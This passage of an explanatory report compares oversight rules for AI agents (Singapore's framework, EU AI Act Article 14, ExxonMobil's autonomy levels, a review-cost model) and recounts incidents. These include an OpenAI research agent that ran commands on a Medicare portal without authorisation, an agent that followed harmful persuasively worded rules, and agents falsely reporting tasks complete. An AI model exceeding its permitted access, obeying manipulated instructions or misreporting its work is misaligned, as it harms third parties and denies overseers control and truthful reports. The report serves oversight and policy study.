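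However, some people do share their agents. OpenClaw reports that most of its security improvements address threats from multiple users. It says that most of its users never face these threats, but that it made the improvements because the people who do face them now use the software in production. Some agents also have to deal with outsiders. An invoice assistant can refuse to take instructions from the supplier Hartmann Paper, but it still has to read the company's emails. Steinberger says that stronger models now handle such material better when the harness marks it as untrusted, but accepts that repeated, unrestricted contact still gives attackers opportunities. Owner-only control also doesn't prevent an agent from falsely telling its owner that a task is complete.

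Another reply, *AI agents aren't going rogue, they're just bad at following instructions* (Boran, 2026), calls for attention to guardrails instead of dystopian stories. The cases give little reason to think that the agents were pursuing goals of their own, but poor instruction-following explains only some of the cases. Ash did what Shapira asked when it reset its email, and it followed the constitution's harmful rules once the researcher had worded them persuasively. An agent that followed instructions better, but was no better at judging who had the right to give them, could have done the same damage more efficiently.

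## Rules that tie oversight to autonomy

The researchers who ran Ash and the other agents decided for themselves how much the agents could do without approval. Governments, companies and research groups have begun to propose rules for that decision. Most of these rules tie the level of human involvement to what could go wrong, but they differ on who sets the limits and whether anyone has to obey them.

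### Singapore's intervention points

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities came out of a conference that Singapore organised in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government safety institutes. A companion report on agents lists ten principles, the last of which is human oversight. The report assumes that people can't approve every action when an agent carries out long chains of them, so it recommends that they decide at defined intervention points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of each action.

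An organisation can combine several kinds of oversight under this principle. The clerk could approve any payment to a new bank account before the invoice assistant makes it (human in the loop) and watch while the assistant reads the mail (human on the loop). The clerk could also check each day's account codes in one batch, or another model could check them first.

The principle also allows "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation relaxes approval as an agent proves reliable. The companion report sets no threshold, so a firm could drop an approval step after 50 correct invoices or after 5,000. The agent's record may also make it look more reliable than it is, because the record includes only the errors that someone noticed. If an agent gets one payment in 100 wrong and reviewers catch 13.6% of the errors, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the agent will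 appear to get only one in 735 wrong. A firm should therefore check a sample of approved payments against bank and supplier records before it relaxes approval.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints, and names four triggers:

- **High-stakes decisions**, such as an unusually large payment.
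- **Irreversible actions**, such as a bank transfer.
- **Outlier behaviour**, such as an invoice assistant that starts searching the payroll database.
- **Boundaries set by the user**, such as a manager's rule that nobody pays Hartmann Paper during a dispute.

A firm can write most of these into the harness in advance. Outlier behaviour is harder because a detector has to recognise it while the agent is running, and will sometimes miss it or raise a false alarm.

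In a case study of OpenClaw, the authority recommends running the off-switch on a separate system that the agent can't alter. The agent Ash could edit its own instruction files, so a stopping rule in those files would not have met this standard.

Both Singapore documents are voluntary. The companion report draws heavily on practices that developers describe, and it doesn't test whether agents with these intervention points cause less harm.

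### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is binding law. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context. The article sets no numbered levels and doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The people in charge must be able to:

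- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

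Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, not on its autonomy. The category covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, and a list of uses that includes recruitment, credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk even if a manager approves every step, while an assistant that pays suppliers without supervision normally would not be. Autonomy does affect how much oversight a high-risk system needs.

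Under the Act, these duties were originally due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An employer that introduces a recruitment agent today has about another year to prepare.

### Separating capability from permission

Engineers at ExxonMobil have proposed a more detailed system for use inside a company. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) compare agents with employees, who may be able to do a task alone but still need a manager's approval. They rate an agent's technical ability from C1 to C5 and what the organisation permits it to do, its Allowed Autonomy Level, from A1 to A5.

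| Level | What the person does | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Starts each task and corrects the result | Carry out one bounded task when called |
| A2, "instructions on" | Makes the decisions and carries them out | Analyse and recommend, but not act |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises the work | Carry out a workflow of several steps, with approval, a way to reverse each action or other protection against harm |
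| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and limits beforehand and handles exceptions | Act without approval of individual steps, even irreversibly |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policies | Make and carry out decisions across the organisation within those policies |

Reviewers choose a level as follows:

1. They rate the agent's capability. This sets a ceiling, so a C3 agent can have no more than A3 permission.
2. They ask whether the risk at a given level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the actions and who is accountable.
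3. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower level. If it is too high even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

ExxonMobil applied this to two multi-agent systems. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Each subagent is rated C3, but together they can diagnose a fault and repair it, so the whole system is rated C4. The company permits only A3 because a badly run repair could corrupt other data. Zheng and colleagues describe the repairs as reversible, but they also warn of errors that nobody notices, and nobody will reverse a bad repair until someone notices it.

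The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is rated C3 but may only give advice (A2), because installing the wrong size of equipment deep in a well is hard to reverse. An engineer at least sees a flawed recommendation before it affects the well.

These cases show how a company can use the levels, but Zheng and colleagues give no error rates or comparisons with other ways of supervising the same systems. They also defer the question of whether different reviewers would choose the same level. Moving up a level can remove the power to act, because an A1 agent may carry out a small task while an A2 agent may only advise. A3 accepts reversibility in place of approval, so readers can't tell from the label whether a person approves anything. The levels also involve no outside body, unlike the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose.

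### What the rules ask of each kind of agent

| Rule | Reactive | Semi-autonomous | Learning | Multi-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's principles and framework | Approval before risky or irreversible steps, even though a person made the request | The same, with less approval as the agent proves reliable | Protection of stored memory as well | Whoever runs the orchestration oversees the whole chain |
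| Article 14, if the use is high-risk | Ways to understand, override and stop the system | The same | The same | The same, for the system as a whole |
| Allowed Autonomy Levels | A1 for one bounded task, A3 or higher for a long run | A3 if a person approves the actions | No level refers to memory | A rating for the combined system |

Learning agents fit these rules least well. Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. It is unclear whether an agent with fixed weights and a growing file of notes continues to learn in this sense. If it doesn't, that duty would not cover a recruitment agent that picked up a manager's prejudices from saved corrections, although the rest of the Act would still apply.

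The Singapore principles handle delegation better than a rule about single agents would. If an orchestrator tells a subagent to pay Hartmann Paper, the operator is still responsible for overseeing the payment.

### Balancing expected harm against the cost of review

None of these rules specifies how much risk justifies an approval step. One way to decide is to compare the harm a review is expected to prevent with the cost of the review. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) take this kind of economic approach in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. They treat delegation to an agent as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for the difficulties that arise when one party acts for another.

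A simple version needs four quantities. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, L the loss if it is, d the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and r the cost of one review. The expected cost of an action is then:

Without review: pL

With review: r + p(1 − d)L

Review is worthwhile when it prevents more expected loss than it costs:

pdL > r

Suppose a firm's agent makes 1,000 payments a month, 900 of €100 and 100 of €4,000. It gets one in 200 wrong, and the firm never recovers the money. A review takes five minutes and costs €2.50, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors. On average, review then saves more than it costs for payments above €2.50 / (0.005 × 0.6), or about €833.

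| Policy | Expected loss | Review cost | Total | Total if reviewers catch only 13.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve nothing | €2,450 | €0 | €2,450 | €2,450 |
| Approve large payments | €1,250 | €250 | €1,500 | €2,428 |
| Approve everything | €980 | €2,500 | €3,480 | €4,617 |

These figures are invented, but they show why requiring approval for only some payments can be better than requiring it for all or none. The savings depend heavily on the reviewer's detection rate. At 13.6%, requiring approval for large payments saves the firm only €22 a month compared with requiring none.

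The error rate p is hard to measure because serious errors are rare. If the agent's error rate fell to one in 2,000, the threshold for review would rise from €833 to about €8,333. But the firm would need about 6,000 consecutive payments without an error, or six months of work, to show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low. A new model or a large change to the agent's memory could make those results out of date.

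The detection rate d can also vary. If reviewers tire as prompts accumulate, they will catch a smaller share of errors when they must approve everything than when they approve only a few large payments. A firm could estimate d by planting harmless errors, and most of r by timing its reviews. It would also have to count delays and any valid payments that reviewers block.

The loss L is often the hardest to estimate. The value of a payment is on the invoice, but a leaked medical record has no agreed price, and one extreme loss can outweigh years of small ones. Some harm also falls on outsiders, so a company that counts only its own losses will review too little. This is a reason for governments to require a minimum amount of review.

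### The case against full autonomy

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell, Ghosh, Luccioni and Pistilli reject removing people entirely, even though a cost calculation could in principle justify it. They are mainly concerned with agents that can write and run their own code outside limits set by people. Safin and Balta summarise their argument as being that risks to people rise steadily with autonomy, so semi-autonomous agents, which keep meaningful human oversight, offer a better balance of risks and benefits.

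One example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported a large Soviet missile attack. People checked the report against other warning systems and found the mistake. A system authorized to respond by itself might not have made that check. Averages can also mislead here, because a single failure of this kind would outweigh any benefit from faster decisions.

The strongest reply is that risk also depends on what the agent can affect. The read-only Autonomous Monitor that Safin and Balta describe may miss a new law or misreport one, but it can't file a document or send money. More autonomy can make any given set of tools riskier, as Mitchell and her co-authors argue, but the total risk can still be small enough to accept. A human reviewer who approves almost everything also adds little protection.

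Part of this disagreement is about definitions, because Mitchell and her co-authors have in mind agents that write code, not monitors with a few fixed tools. The harder question is whether developers can keep a capable agent within the limits they intend. Describing an agent as read-only gives false reassurance if it can find its own way to run commands on someone else's server, as an OpenAI agent with a research task did in June 2026.

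### The Medicare portal breach

OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

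The agent discovered that it could send commands to the server through the portal's public reporting interface without logging in. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, personal information or credentials, had deleted anything, or had kept a way to regain access.

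In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI confirms that its models accessed government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation, and apologises for its response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that four government systems were reached.

| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
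| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff found the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirmed the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of it | 92 |

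OpenAI noticed the breach only when it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs. Bot Mutiny reports that the review followed a separate incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then delayed reporting the breach because it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, and it now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It sent the email to an inbox for security tips from the public, which the agency's staff checked once a day.

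The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate. It also faulted the government's procedures, which were designed for malicious attacks and didn't bring the wider implications to senior officials early enough.

OpenAI's records were good enough to reconstruct the agent's actions weeks later, so oversight after the fact worked in that respect. But nobody could have found the breach by reading through the runs, because reading a billion of them at one minute each would take a person about 1,900 years. Review on this scale needs software to flag suspicious runs, and it can prevent harm only if it happens while the agent is still running.

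The agent was reactive in the sense used here, because it was carrying out a task it had been given. A person could reasonably have approved the request to research medical spending, so approval at the start would not have helped. Singapore's trigger for outlier behaviour might have helped, because the failed attempt to get non-public health data was a warning sign, and a harness that paused the agent then could have stopped it before it reached the Medicare portal. A list of permitted websites might not have been enough, since the agent got in through a public page.

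Article 14 would probably not have applied even if the portal had been European. Research into medical spending is not one of the listed uses, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, though not testing in real-world conditions. An Allowed Autonomy Level would have helped only if software had enforced it, because the agent got access that OpenAI hadn't authorised.

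The Australian government has responded to OpenAI's Medicare breach with plans that don't depend on an agent's level of autonomy. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents quickly. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects of the breach minor but said a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

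The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. If the time limit ran from when a company discovered an incident, such a rule could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have shortened the 54 days before that, and a company that never looked for incidents would have nothing to report. The review also proposes making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it had developed, which could address this gap. Whether that would lead companies to monitor agents during training depends on what the courts accept as reasonable.
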